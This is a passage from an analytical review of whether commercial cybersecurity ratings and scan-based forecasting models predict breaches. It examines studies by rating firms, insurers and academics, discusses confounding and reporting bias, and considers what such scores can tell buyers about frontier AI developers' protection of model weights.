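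Their own results suggest that the problem remains. A model given only each organization's business sector reached an AUC of 90.7 percent on general incidents, almost as high as the 92.3 percent from all 1,013 technology features. VCDB contains many schools and universities, while the non-victims include many information companies. One of the most influential technologies in the model was Omni CMS, a publishing system made for universities, so some technology features probably just indicate an organization's sector.

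Adding the technology features to the sector raised the AUC to 94.9 percent on general incidents, and from 80.6 to 89.5 percent on ransomware. The researchers also argue that some sectors really are at greater risk, so a risk model should take the sector into account. That is a good argument for an insurer, who doesn't need to know why universities have more incidents. But knowing the sector doesn't help a buyer compare companies in the same sector, as frontier developers are. A stronger test would compare victims with non-victims of the same sector and size.

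Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025) found a similar effect in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*. They combined incident records with 527 facts about businesses, such as opening hours and licenses, and found that customer reviews were among the facts that improved their estimates of cyber risk. Reviews probably reflect how large and well known a business is, but they have no direct bearing on its security.

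Fesenko, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models*, trained a simple model to distinguish victims from non-victims in the address registries using only the words in their names. It reached an AUC of 81.5 percent. Words such as "health", "hospital" and "university" predicted a victim, while "Beijing", "computer" and "cable" predicted a non-victim. Chinese organizations are common in the registries but rare in the incident database, probably because their breaches seldom become public.

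The researchers then made the comparison harder by favoring non-victims whose names the simple model had mistaken for victims' names. They also added organizations that had an incident at some point, but used data from at least a year before or after it. In these cases a model can't succeed by recognizing the type of organization and has to detect that something has changed.

Fesenko and colleagues used this design and 7,120 victim records to rebuild the 2015 method of Liu and colleagues and test it on incidents from 2024 and 2025. The random forest reached an AUC of 74.4 percent, and a small neural network using the same data reached 77.5 percent. The rates that Liu and colleagues reported correspond to an AUC of about 90 percent or more.

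The harder comparison probably accounts for part of the difference, but the new study also had worse data in some respects. It covered too many victims to trace their addresses by hand, and about one in ten of its automatic matches was wrong. Its data on network faults came only from December 2024, after many of the incidents had happened. At least four of the eleven blacklists from 2015 had shut down, so the researchers used a different collection. Still, an AUC of 75 to 80 percent is probably a more realistic estimate of what scans can achieve than the 2015 results. If so, fewer than 8 percent of the flags in the earlier example would be correct.

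At the other extreme, *STRisk* (Hammouchi, Nejjari and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC above 98 percent for hacking breaches at American organizations. The researchers combined scans with Twitter data, such as how often people shared posts about a company. With scans alone, the AUC was about 12 points lower. The Twitter data covered the whole period from 2016 to September 2019, so for many victims it probably included reactions to the breach itself. One of the paper's example posts for a victim is about hackers planting a backdoor.

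Hammouchi and colleagues also tried to correct for unreported breaches. They used preliminary models to find organizations that looked like victims among the 3,016 non-victims, and relabelled 347 of them as victims before training the final model. Some of these organizations may have had a breach, but the only evidence was the preliminary models' predictions. Wherever such an organization appears in the test data, the final model is scored as correct if its prediction matches the earlier label. For both reasons, the 98 percent shouldn't count as evidence that anyone can forecast breaches so well.

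### What the incident records contain

A forecasting model can learn only from recorded incidents. According to Guo and colleagues, an attack enters a database only after someone detects, reports and records it. Cases are lost at each step. An IBM survey they cite found that companies take more than 200 days on average to detect a data breach. Companies also have little reason to report one, since the news may scare off customers and investors. Recorded breaches in the United States increased substantially after states began passing notification laws. Those laws mainly cover personal data, so they would not normally apply to the theft of a company's model weights.

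Public incident databases are large, but their records vary in quality. VCDB has more than 10,000 records, but only about 3,000 of them are rated medium or high confidence. The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database, which Fesenko and colleagues used, has more than 14,000 records that researchers reviewed by hand.

But its dates were often wrong, because some records gave the day of a news article instead of the day of the incident. Fesenko and colleagues used a second database to correct 4,700 dates, by a median of 25 days. In a sample of 48 records, this raised the share of correct dates from 77 to 92 percent. If an attack began weeks before its recorded date, the signals from just before that date may already include traces of the attack, so a model that uses them may be detecting an attack already under way instead of forecasting one.

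The incidents in the 2015 experiment were mostly attacks on websites. Of the roughly 700 from VCDB, 368 were attacks on web applications, 59 involved ordinary criminal malware and only 16 were espionage. Another 213 lacked enough detail to classify. The two smaller lists added 113 defaced websites and 104 attacks that knocked a site offline. Liu and colleagues had enough cases to test only the web application attacks separately, and the model did about as well on those as on the whole set. Espionage was so rare in the data that the model could have missed all 16 cases and still reached a true positive rate of 90 percent.

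They also removed thefts of equipment, physical tampering and deliberate misuse by employees. The experiments by Sarabi and colleagues and by Hammouchi and colleagues kept only hacking, malware and similar attacks from outside. Excluding the other incidents is sensible for testing scans, because a badly configured server has little to do with whether an employee steals files. But intelligence services also recruit employees, and none of these results apply to that kind of attack.

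Liu and colleagues tested whether unreported incidents would make their model less accurate. They relabelled randomly chosen victims as non-victims, and the results didn't change, because a hundred or so mislabelled organizations among nearly three million will almost never end up in the training data. The test shows that the model still works when incidents are missing at random. But espionage incidents are not missing at random, because spies try to go unnoticed. If recorded victims differ systematically from unrecorded ones, a model trained on recorded victims may not identify the others.

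### Adding the attacker's motive

Scans don't show who might want to attack an organization, as Rosenzweig conceded. Liu and colleagues write that their method isn't aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives, such as the Sony breach, even though Sony scored 0.90. They interpret the score as how likely an organization is to fall victim if someone targets it, and add that all major organizations should assume that someone does.

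That assumption is reasonable for AI labs, but the model was trained on data about attackers who mostly defaced websites or broke into web applications. At best, its score estimates how well an organization would withstand similar attackers.

Some researchers have also tried to predict who will attack. *Assessing and Prioritizing Ransomware Risk Based on Historical Victim Data* (2025) describes a model that uses the profiles of past victims to narrow down which ransomware groups are likely to target an organization. The groups change their methods and targets, so the model needs regular updates. It also depends on a long public record of each group's victims, which exists for ransomware groups, but barely any exists for intelligence services.

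Fesenko and colleagues used news coverage to estimate an organization's risk of an incident in the next 30 days. Their software searched millions of articles and podcast transcripts from the previous nine months for passages about the organization, its country and its industry, such as reports of conflicts between the country and other states, new regulations or controversies around the company. A language model turned these passages into numbers, and a second model used the numbers to estimate the risk.

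The news alone gave an AUC of 71.4 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for the scans alone. Combining the news, the scans and a database of world events gave 81.3 percent, so the news contains information that the scans lack. For forecasts a year ahead, the gain over the scans alone was much smaller, from 77.3 to 78.6 percent, perhaps because political tensions change faster than a company's habits.

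The model that used only news predicted a larger share of attacks by states and political activists than of attacks by criminals. The researchers consider this plausible because criminals are more opportunistic and states respond more to political events. This finding is the most encouraging so far for forecasting state attacks from public information, but it covers only attacks that became public, and many of those were probably acts meant to be noticed, such as sabotage and protest.

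A forecast based on news also differs from a security rating because it estimates how likely someone is to attack a company, not how well the company would withstand an attack. All the frontier developers get constant press coverage, and governments treat their work as strategically important, so such a model would probably rate them all as high risk. A customer would learn very little from it about which developer protects its weights best.

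## Do commercial scores correlate with breaches?

The finished scores that raters sell need to be tested against breaches separately from researchers' own models. Nearly all the evidence comes from people with some tie to a rating company, even if they only rely on it for data. All of it is observational, meaning the studies compare the later breach records of companies that happened to have good or bad scores.

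### Studies by the rating companies

Bitsight's best-known figure, from about 2015, is that companies it rated 400 or below were more than five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as companies it rated 700 or above. Fagan reports in *From the Server Room to the Board Room* that Bitsight compared the ratings of 27,458 companies with 2,671 breaches from a registry kept by Advisen, an insurance consultancy. The study covered two years and 22 sectors, according to Bitsight's data sheet.

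Neither summary gives the share of companies in each group that had a breach, or the number of companies rated 400 or below. Neither mentions an adjustment for company size, or whether Bitsight took the ratings before the breaches. If it took some of them afterward, part of the correlation exists because a reported breach lowers a company's Bitsight rating.

SecurityScorecard's figure is larger. Sohval found that a company with an F was 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as a company with an A. His 16,583 breaches came from VCDB, a commercial collection, the US health department and requests to state attorneys general, among other sources. For each grade g, Sohval computed

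R(g) = r(g) / r(A), where r(g) = breached companies with grade g / all companies with grade g

He publishes the ratio R but not the rates r, so a reader can't tell whether an F means a 2 percent or a 50 percent chance of a breach.

The ratio probably overstates how well the score predicts breaches. Sohval used the same breaches to set the weights and to test the score, and he doesn't mention holding back a separate group of companies for the test. A formula tuned to one set of data nearly always fits that data better than new data. He also writes that the ratio is 79 percent higher than under the previous scoring method, which puts the old ratio at about 7.7. The old weights were presumably based less on these breaches, so 7.7 may be closer to what a customer can expect.

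Sohval matched victims with non-victims by footprint size, which is more control than Bitsight's summaries describe. But he drew the non-victims from companies that other users follow on SecurityScorecard's platform. A company whose customers watch its grade has a reason to keep that grade high, so these non-victims may have had better grades than unwatched companies that were just as secure.

ISS-Corporate, which advises companies on governance, sells a score from 300 to 850. In *Managing Cyber Risk*, Clare and O'Leary tested it on 2,928 companies from the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, using incident reports mainly from 32 state databases. The 310 companies that reported at least one incident in 2022 or 2023 had significantly lower scores than the rest. This comparison favors the score, because the model that produces it was trained on reported incidents and takes the company's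 size and sector into account. They also report that, among companies with an incident, the score ranked them by the number of people affected. Larger companies hold more people's records, so a score that includes size could produce this ranking without measuring security.

### Insurance records

Insurance brokers have some of the best records of incidents, because clients have to report what happened to make a claim. The most informative study using such records is *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, from the broker Marsh McLennan in October 2022. Bitsight supplied its ratings, and Marsh McLennan compared them with its own incident records, which it didn't share with Bitsight. Marsh McLennan didn't disclose whether anyone paid for the work.

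The analysts matched about 12,000 of Marsh McLennan's insurance clients to Bitsight's data and followed them from 2018 to 2021. They counted an incident when a malicious attack led a client to notify its insurer or make a claim. They used each company's rating from the start of the year, so it preceded the incidents. Of almost 16,000 company-years (one company observed for one year), 2.35 percent, or roughly 375, had an incident. Bitsight (2022) cited data on 365,000 organizations when it announced the results, but that is the size of the data set it had supplied, about thirty times the number of companies in the analysis.

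Companies rated between 300 and 500 were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or more. This is a relative risk. Marsh McLennan didn't publish the absolute risk for each band, which is the share of companies in the band that have an incident in a year. The right-hand column of the table is therefore based on the assumption that 15 in every 1,000 of the best-rated companies have an incident in a year.

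| Bitsight rating | Risk relative to the best band | Companies with an incident per 1,000, if the best band has 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1 | 15 |
| 700 to 750 | 1.1 | 17 |
| 650 to 700 | 1.5 | 23 |
| 500 to 650 | 3.2 | 48 |
| 300 to 500 | 4.8 | 72 |

On this assumption, 928 of every 1,000 companies in the worst band get through the year without a recorded incident. The true figure can't be very different. The best band's risk must be below the average of 2.35 percent, because every other band has a higher risk. The worst band's risk is 4.8 times the best band's, so it must be below about 11 percent. An earlier study by Verisk, which models risks for insurers, did produce absolute figures. Bitsight summarizes them as a breach probability of less than 1 percent for ratings of 700 or more and nearly 3 percent for ratings below 500.

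A company rated 720 was hardly more likely to have an incident than one rated 780, and most of the increase in risk came in the bands below 650. The rating can therefore help a buyer spot a badly run supplier, but it is little help in choosing between two decent ones.

To rank Bitsight's measures, the analysts used a rank-biserial correlation, which is the AUC rescaled so that 50 percent becomes zero and 60 percent becomes 0.2. The overall rating came fifth, behind four of its own components: the speed of patching, outdated software on computers, outdated software on phones, and signs of unwanted programs on the company's machines. Bitsight had given these components too little weight, and it planned to use the study when it next revised the formula. Later versions of the rating may therefore be partly based on data from Marsh McLennan's clients, so a new test on the same clients would be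 less independent than the old one.

Encryption settings and certificates correlated only weakly with the incidents, although encryption settings ranked first in Sohval's data. The Marsh McLennan paper does not establish why, but mentions differences in what insurance policies cover as a possible reason. These two components make up a quarter of the Bitsight rating, and whether they deserve that weight depends on which breach records one trusts.

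Marsh McLennan also worked with SecurityScorecard, Bitsight's main competitor. SecurityScorecard announced in January 2022 that Marsh McLennan's analysts would use its data (SecurityScorecard, 2022), and it published the joint study, *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, in 2023. A project team from both firms, including Sohval, matched about 12,000 companies to incidents from 2019 to 2021. The incidents included accidents and events that clients reported in case a claim followed.

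Seven of SecurityScorecard's measures correlated with incidents across the whole sample. Endpoint security, which measures outdated browsers and operating systems, ranked first. The total score, the grade most users look at, was not among the seven. It ranked first only among the 172 companies in arts, entertainment and recreation. The study doesn't report relative risks for good and bad grades, so its results can't be compared with the relative risk of 13.8 that SecurityScorecard published a year later.

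It does give the incident rate by company size:

| Annual revenue | Companies | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | 8,092 | 1.6% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 3,062 | 7% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 559 | 9.3% |
| More than $1 billion | 955 | 9.9% |

These rates are only approximate, since they imply an overall rate of nearly 4 percent, while the study reports 3.1 percent. Still, the largest companies were about six times as likely to have an incident as the smallest. That gap is wider than the one between companies with the best and worst Bitsight ratings in the broker's other study, and anyone can look up a company's revenue without scanning its systems. Among companies with revenue between $500 million and $1 billion, none of SecurityScorecard's measures showed a link to incidents that could be distinguished from statistical noise.

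### A test for investors

IHS Markit, a financial data company, partnered with Bitsight in 2018 to sell indicators for choosing stocks, so it too had an interest in finding that the ratings work. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* (2019) covers an average of 4,200 listed companies. The analysts compared each company's Bitsight rating with its industry median and counted breaches in the following month. The data run from January 2014 through July 2019.

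The pattern was clearest in North America, which also had the most breaches. Of 934 breaches there, 555 were at companies rated below their industry's median and 379 at companies rated above it. If about half the companies were on each side of the median, those below it had roughly one and a half times the risk of those above it. The vendors' multiples are much larger partly because the vendors compare companies at the two ends of the scale, where there are few.

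Elsewhere there were too few breaches to conclude much. In the developed countries of Europe, companies rated more than 200 points above their industry's median had a monthly breach frequency of 0.26 percent, based on a single breach. That was almost the same as the 0.27 percent for companies rated more than 200 points below the median.

Comparing companies within an industry controls for differences between industries, such as banking and media, but not for differences in company size. Large companies had lower ratings in every region. In Europe, companies worth more than $5 billion averaged 605, while those worth less than $1 billion averaged 667. Past breaches also count toward the rating, so a large company that is breached repeatedly will have a low rating partly for that reason.

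The study also lists victims' average ratings by the number of records lost, but its text doesn't discuss the pattern. Among 322 North American breaches that became known within 90 days, companies that lost no records were rated on average 91 points below their industry's median, while those that lost more than 100,000 were only 35 points below. The European figures show the same pattern. The largest category includes only 24 breaches in North America and 12 in Europe, so the pattern may be due to chance. But it is the reverse of what Clare and O'Leary report for the ISS score, and if it is real, ratings would be less useful for anticipating rare and very damaging thefts.

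### Academic studies

University researchers have no ratings to sell, but the three main academic studies all rely on Bitsight's data.

Edwards and colleagues, one of whom worked at Bitsight at the time, tested how closely individual signals tracked botnet infections. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two measures put all organizations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. File sharing per employee had a correlation of 0.725 with infected machines per employee. The correlations for the other signals were far weaker: 0.176 for faulty encryption settings, 0.174 for certificate faults and 0.138 for risky services such as exposed databases. When the researchers looked at each industry separately, file sharing was the only signal with a consistent effect.

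They calculate that organizations that allow file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee as those that don't. But in their equation, that factor compares an organization with one shared file per employee to one with none, and hardly any organization shares that much. Nine in ten of those with any file sharing had fewer than one shared file per 50 employees. At one per 50, the same equation gives a factor of about 12.

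Some results were unexpected. Organizations with at least one detected infection had slightly fewer faults in their encryption settings than organizations with none. The researchers suspect that no organization goes a year without an infection, so many in the "clean" group had infections that nobody detected.

The study's main limit is that its outcome is infected machines rather than breaches. Bitsight counts both file sharing and infections in its rating, so a correlation between them doesn't show that the rating predicts breaches. Edwards and colleagues also checked a small set of breaches and found that the victims were more likely to have infections and file sharing, but they call this finding preliminary.

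*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) used data on actual breaches. American hospitals must report any breach that affects more than 500 people to the health department, which publishes the list. The study covered 257 hospitals that had a breach between 2014 and 2019 and 331 that didn't, matched on characteristics such as ownership, number of beds and revenue. It used six years of Bitsight ratings for each hospital, a total of 3,528 hospital-years.

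Their statistical model compares each hospital with itself in other years, so differences between hospitals that don't change over time, such as size or whether they train doctors, can't produce the result. This makes the design stronger than a simple comparison of good and bad companies. For the month of a breach and the year after, they also substituted the hospital's rating from the month before the breach, so that the breach couldn't lower the rating used to predict it.

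Each additional rating point was associated with 0.6 percent lower odds of a breach (the chance of a breach divided by the chance of none). Over 100 points, that compounds to about 45 percent lower odds. The link is unlikely to be due to chance, but the estimate is rough. For a hospital rated 400, the estimated probability of a breach in a year is 38 percent, with a margin of error from 2.5 to 74 percent. For ratings of 450 and above, the margin of error includes zero.

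These probabilities are also far too high to apply to hospitals in general. Choi and Johnson built their sample around the 257 hospitals that had a breach, which make up 44 percent of the sample but only about 5 percent of the roughly 4,800 hospitals they started from. The paper's abstract gives a range of 14 to 33 percent for low ratings, but the body gives 38 to 49 percent. The finding that a hospital's risk was higher in years when its rating was lower doesn't depend on any of these numbers.

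Choi and Johnson say that they couldn't account for every change at a hospital over time, such as a major new computer system, and that Bitsight can alter its formula. They also note that many hospital breaches come from human error, such as a lost device or an employee looking at records without permission. A scan can't detect either, so if the rating is related to these breaches, it must be as a sign of the hospital's general carefulness.

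Bitsight provided the data for the paper but no funding. Johnson had advised the company in its early years and still held stock options in it, which the paper discloses. Bitsight presents the work as an "independent study".

Neither study measures how much a rating adds to what a buyer already knows. Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022) come closest in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*. They studied all 38,345 health care, oil and gas, and retail companies in Bitsight's database. According to breach records from Bitsight and VCDB, 3.29 percent of these companies had a breach between May 2017 and May 2020. The researchers trained three models on 70 percent of the companies and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits.

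| Information in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sector and number of employees | 76.5% |
| The same, plus the company's Bitsight scores | 77.8% |
| The same, plus data on its suppliers | 78.8% |

Sector and headcount alone accounted for most of the models' ability to predict breaches. Adding the scores, which require worldwide scanning, raised the AUC by 1.3 percentage points. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, and it may well be worth the price for an insurer. But it is small, and the scores didn't noticeably improve detection among the companies that the models ranked as most at risk. Only this gain matters for comparing frontier developers, because they share a sector and headcount is a poor indicator of which of them is careful.

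The third model uses data on suppliers because many attackers get in through them. Hu and colleagues inferred who supplies whom from domain records, links on websites and published information. They counted each company's suppliers and its suppliers' suppliers, sorted the products it buys by risk, and added the suppliers' Bitsight scores and past breaches. The model raised its estimate most for companies with 100 employees or fewer and an unusually large supplier network. In the abstract, Hu and colleagues attribute an improvement of 2.3 points to the supplier data, but 1.3 of these came from the companies' own scores.

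Hu and colleagues accept that their supplier data may partly measure how complicated a company's systems are, because a company with many suppliers also tends to have complicated systems. They add that companies report breaches inconsistently and that ratings miss many aspects of internal security.

### Claims and internal defenses

The largest test against insurance claims so far is Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024). Gallagher Re arranges reinsurance (insurance for insurers), so it collects claims data from many insurers. The study covered more than 62,000 companies in 67 countries and just over 1,000 claims above a set amount. Bitsight supplied the scan data and didn't see the claims. Gallagher Re has a commercial interest in the results because it sells insurers tools that use such data, but it has tested several raters and doesn't depend on any one of them.

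The analysts built their own model from Bitsight's components instead of testing the headline rating. Using scan data alone, the model's worst-ranked fifth of companies were 3.17 times as likely to have a claim as its best-ranked fifth. Adding revenue, industry, country and the amount of insurance raised the ratio to 6.93. Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024) attributed the near-sevenfold difference to weak security controls, although more than half of it appears only when the company data is included.

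Revenue was the strongest predictor in the combined model, followed by the number of internet addresses and the country. Whether Bitsight's researchers had partly mapped a company by hand also helped to predict claims at every level of revenue, although this reflects Bitsight's work rather than the company's defenses. Perhaps Bitsight gives this attention to companies its customers ask about, and those companies also attract attackers.

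Gallagher Re estimates that an insurer that dropped the worst-ranked fifth of companies would have lowered its ratio of claims to premiums by about 16 percent. Among the other four fifths, the model was of little use for distinguishing between companies. Those with excellent externally visible defenses didn't have materially fewer claims than those with good ones, and an earlier Gallagher Re study had found the same. A frontier developer that takes security at all seriously probably belongs in the upper four fifths. If so, a scan could identify an unusually careless developer, but it couldn't rank the others.

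The most predictive signals also differed by type of attack. The mail records DKIM and SPF best predicted claims over fraudulent business email, and patching speed best predicted ransomware claims. Gallagher Re is less sure of the email result because insurers sometimes misclassify claims. Like other breach records, claims leave out espionage that the victim never notices.

Marsh McLennan has used claims to study defenses inside companies as well. Its clients fill in a self-assessment covering 12 security controls, and the analysts compare the answers with later claims. According to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), these five controls did most to lower the likelihood of a claim:

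- hardening, which means switching off functions that a system doesn't need and tightening its settings
- endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each computer that watches for signs of an intruder
- logging and monitoring of activity on the network
- security training for employees, with simulated phishing emails
- planning for how to respond to an attack

Scanners can detect some hardening on internet-facing machines, but not whether anyone reads the logs, whether EDR runs on every laptop or whether staff have rehearsed for an attack. Companies that held regular rehearsals were 13 percent less likely to have a material incident. Each additional 25 percent of a company's computers with EDR was associated with a further 10 percent decrease, and phishing-resistant login methods were associated with 9 percent fewer breaches than other methods. Marsh McLennan reported larger effects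 earlier, in 2023, with a factor of about 2.2 each for EDR, monitoring and patching serious flaws within a week.

The scan's ratio of 3.17 doesn't show that a scan is more informative than knowledge of internal defenses, because Gallagher Re compared the two ends of a score that combines many signals, whereas Marsh McLennan estimated the effect of one control at a time. The self-assessments are also weaker evidence than they look, because a company that wants insurance has a reason to describe its defenses favorably.

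None of these studies applies both methods to the same companies and tests them against the same insurance claims, as a fair comparison would require. Marsh McLennan could run one, since it has already matched thousands of its clients to data from two rating companies and collects those clients' self-assessments and claims.

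## Do the scores measure security? Comparisons between raters and causal criticism

A score can correlate with breaches without measuring security, because a company's size and sector also predict breaches. Ratings are reliable if different raters reach the same result for the same company, and valid if the result tracks how secure the company really is. Two bathroom scales that both show three kilograms too much are reliable but not valid. If they show different weights for the same person, at least one must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the person's true weight.

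Comparing raters is an easy test that needs no breach records. Suppose two raters' scores each correlate with true security at 0.7, and their errors are unrelated. The scores should then correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the actual figure is lower, at least one rater's correlation with true security is below 0.7. A higher figure is harder to interpret. Raters collect many of the same signals and consult the same address registries, so they may agree only because they make the same mistakes.

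### Four ratings of one university

Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, compared raters' reports on the University at Albany, the American public university where they work. They invited ten raters, but six wanted a fee first, so the comparison covers the other four.

| Rater | Score | Rater's verdict | Share of the maximum | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
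| FICO | 482 of 850 | High risk | 57% | 33% |
| Bitsight | 540–570 of 900 | Basic, bottom 30% of education | 60–63% | 45–49% |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 of 10 | Bottom 20% of education | 68% | 64% |
| ComplyScore | 80 of 100 | B | 80% | 80% |

Keskin and colleagues divided each score by the highest possible score and got a range of 57 to 80 percent. This makes the scores look closer than they are, because Bitsight's scale starts at 250 and RiskRecon's at 1. The last column instead shows how far up its scale each score lies, assuming that FICO's scale starts at 300, as its credit scores do, and ComplyScore's at zero. The range is then 33 to 80 percent.

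Neither conversion is fully satisfactory, because 60 percent means something different for each rater if one places most organizations near the top of its scale and another spreads them evenly. Comparing the university with its peers avoids this problem and shows better agreement between the raters. Bitsight and RiskRecon both placed it well below most educational organizations, and FICO put it in its highest-risk group. ComplyScore is the exception, but its full assessment relies largely on a questionnaire, and the 80 was only an initial score.

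The reports conflict more in their details. Bitsight considered botnet infections and outgoing spam highly likely, but RiskRecon gave the university a perfect 10 out of 10 on signs of current compromise, and ComplyScore reported no infections in the past 12 months. Bitsight also criticized out-of-date certificates, but RiskRecon gave the university's web encryption 8.6 out of 10, slightly above the sector average of 8.2. RiskRecon, Bitsight and FICO did agree that the university's websites had faults, and RiskRecon gave its web applications only 2.2 out of 10.

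The conflict over infections is the most serious, because infected machines carry the most weight in Bitsight's rating. Keskin and colleagues attribute the differences to the raters' methods, their private data sources and the extra risk factors that some of them consider. The raters may also have attributed different addresses to the university, or only some may have counted students' laptops. The paper doesn't compare which addresses each rater included, so we can't tell whether either explanation is right.

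A single case shows that raters can disagree, but not how often or by how much. It also can't show which rater was right, because nobody checked the reports against an inspection of the university's systems. Hanad and colleagues cite the study as evidence of "substantial disagreement" between raters about the same organizations, although it covered only one organization.

Keskin and colleagues call for a comparison across many organizations, but nobody seems to have published one. Marsh McLennan could probably produce it from the Bitsight and SecurityScorecard data it holds. For now, a customer comparing AI developers should at least use the same rater for all of them, and shouldn't assume that a second rater would rank them in the same order.

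### Copying one platform's scores

The July 2026 study by Hanad and colleagues is much larger, but it examines only one commercial platform's mail security score, so it doesn't compare raters. The platform computes this score, which ranges from 0 to 100, from up to 40 checks. The researchers reduced 375,408 records to 5,188 distinct combinations of check results, then trained a model to approximate the platform's secret formula.

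The model's predictions were off by an average of 0.78 points, compared with 1.46 points without information about which checks applied to each organization. The model did worse on low-scoring organizations, which tended to have fewer applicable checks.

The researchers hid some of the 40 checks from the finished model to find out how much the number of checks matters. With 22 left, about 2 percent of the predictions moved by more than two points. With 18 left, 69 percent did. With 10 left, the predictions rose by an average of 20 points.

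These results show only how closely the model approximates the platform's own scores. The researchers never compared its predictions with breaches or inspections, so even a perfect match would not show that the scores are accurate. They also warn against treating the jump between 22 and 18 checks as a property of the platform's formula.

The study points to an easy improvement, which is for raters to publish the number of applicable checks next to the score. Buyers could then tell whether a company failed many checks or had few that applied to it.

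### Security as a hidden cause

Even if all raters agreed, they could be measuring something other than security. Woods and Böhme address this problem with a causal model in which security is a latent factor, something that affects what happens but that nobody can observe directly. A pupil's ability in mathematics is also latent, but a teacher can estimate it from exam answers because ability helps to cause correct answers. Similarly, good security causes fast patching and valid certificates, so researchers use these as indicators of it.

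*Patchwork security* (Ethembabaoglu, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the defenses of Dutch municipalities, sets out the rest of the model. The chain begins with a threat, meaning attackers who want something from the organization. Their chances of getting in depend on its surface exposure (the number and variety of openings they can try) and on preventive measures such as patching. If they get in, the harm depends on the value of what they reach and on reactive measures such as detecting the intruders and restoring systems.

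A scan covers part of the surface exposure and gives some clues about preventive security. Breach records cover only the compromises that an organization notices and discloses. To use one as a test of the other, a researcher has to account for everything in between. In simplified form:

recorded breaches = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that the company detects and reports the breach

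Better security makes attacks less likely to succeed, but better monitoring, which is part of security, makes them more likely to be detected. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025), which tests a risk-scoring method on 15 organizations, lists among its limitations that organizations better able to trace events in their systems also record more incidents for the same exposure.

The number of attempted attacks depends mainly on what attackers hope to gain. Companies with valuable data have a reason to invest in security, so the best defended companies may also face the most attacks. Keskin and colleagues similarly point out that a supplier with good security still attracts attackers, because a break-in there can give them access to all its customers.

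An invented example shows how these effects can make secure companies look insecure. There are 10,000 well-defended companies, most of them large, and 10,000 poorly defended ones, most of them small. Attackers make 20 serious attempts a year on each large company and two on each small one. An attempt is twice as likely to succeed against poor defenses. Well-defended companies detect and report 75 percent of their breaches, while poorly defended companies detect and report 50 percent.

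| Defenses and size | Companies | Attempts per company | Chance of success | Breaches | Recorded breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, large | 8,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 160 | 120 |
| Good, small | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 4 | 3 |
| Poor, large | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 80 | 40 |
| Poor, small | 8,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 32 | 16 |

Good defenses halve the chance that any attempt succeeds, but the well-defended companies have 123 recorded breaches and the poorly defended ones have 56. Someone who looked only at these totals would conclude that good defenses more than double the risk of a breach.

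When companies of the same size are compared, the poorly defended ones correctly appear riskier. Among large companies, 2 percent of the poorly defended and 1.5 percent of the well-defended have a recorded breach. But the poorly defended companies' true risk is twice as high, while their recorded risk is only a third higher, because they detect and report a smaller share of their breaches. If that share were below 37.5 percent, they would look safer than the well-defended companies even in this comparison.

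Woods and Böhme found the same kind of reversal in real studies that use simple statistics, where organizations that spend more on security or install more updates seem to suffer more compromises. But in studies that account for threat and exposure, indicators of security explain an important part of the differences in how often organizations are compromised, especially when researchers combine several indicators. That supports the raters' practice of combining many signals, since the errors in individual signals partly cancel out.

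Confounding, in which a third factor such as company size affects both the score and the number of breaches, can also make a rating look better than it is. IHS Markit found that large companies had lower Bitsight ratings, and large companies had more incidents in Marsh McLennan's records. Attackers' interest in large companies could therefore produce part of the correlation between low ratings and breaches, even if the ratings measured security badly. Choi and Johnson's study of hospitals is less open to this criticism because it compares each hospital with itself in other years.

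Frontier developers are all attractive targets, so differences in attackers' interest matter less among them than between a bank and a bakery. But there are too few of them for a statistical test, and reporting remains a serious problem. If one developer discloses a theft and another reports nothing, the first may have better monitoring, in which case counting disclosed incidents would penalize the more careful company.

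### Does visible care reflect care elsewhere?

Many security practitioners object that a scan covers too little of an organization to represent the whole. The security researcher Dan Geer and Jason Crabtree, the head of a security and risk company, make this objection in a column for the computing association USENIX (2019). They give the use of external scan data "as a proxy for holistic security posture" as one of five examples of how people overstate what a metric can support. They also criticize weak correlations with poorly sampled breaches. The column gives no data on ratings, so it is expert opinion rather than a test.

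The raters reply that a company's care in visible matters suggests care elsewhere, as Sohval argued with the comparison to speeding tickets. This is plausible, and in a small company one administrator may well look after both the public servers and the internal systems. The argument is weaker for a large company, where the team that renews website certificates may never touch the systems that hold the most valuable data.

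The best direct test would compare outside grades with thorough internal inspections of the same organizations. None of the breach studies does this, but Edwards and colleagues offer a rough substitute by comparing visible faults with botnet infections, which show that something went wrong on machines inside an organization. Organizations with more certificate and encryption faults did tend to have more infections, but the correlations were only about 0.17. Squaring that figure gives 0.03, so the organizations' ranking on either kind of fault accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in their ranking on infections. A buyer can therefore infer very little about a company's other habits from its neglect of certificates.

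Ethembabaoglu's thesis helps explain why the link is weak. Ethembabaoglu and three colleagues used two public scanning services to search 322 Dutch municipalities for servers running software with known flaws, and found 154. They then asked 29 security professionals who worked for 54 of the municipalities whether the findings were right and why nobody had fixed the servers.

The professionals confirmed every finding that the Dutch researchers discussed with them. This is better than Black Kite's check for Rapid Reset, where fewer than half of the flags were correct, but the Dutch researchers established only that the servers ran the software the scan had identified. They did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

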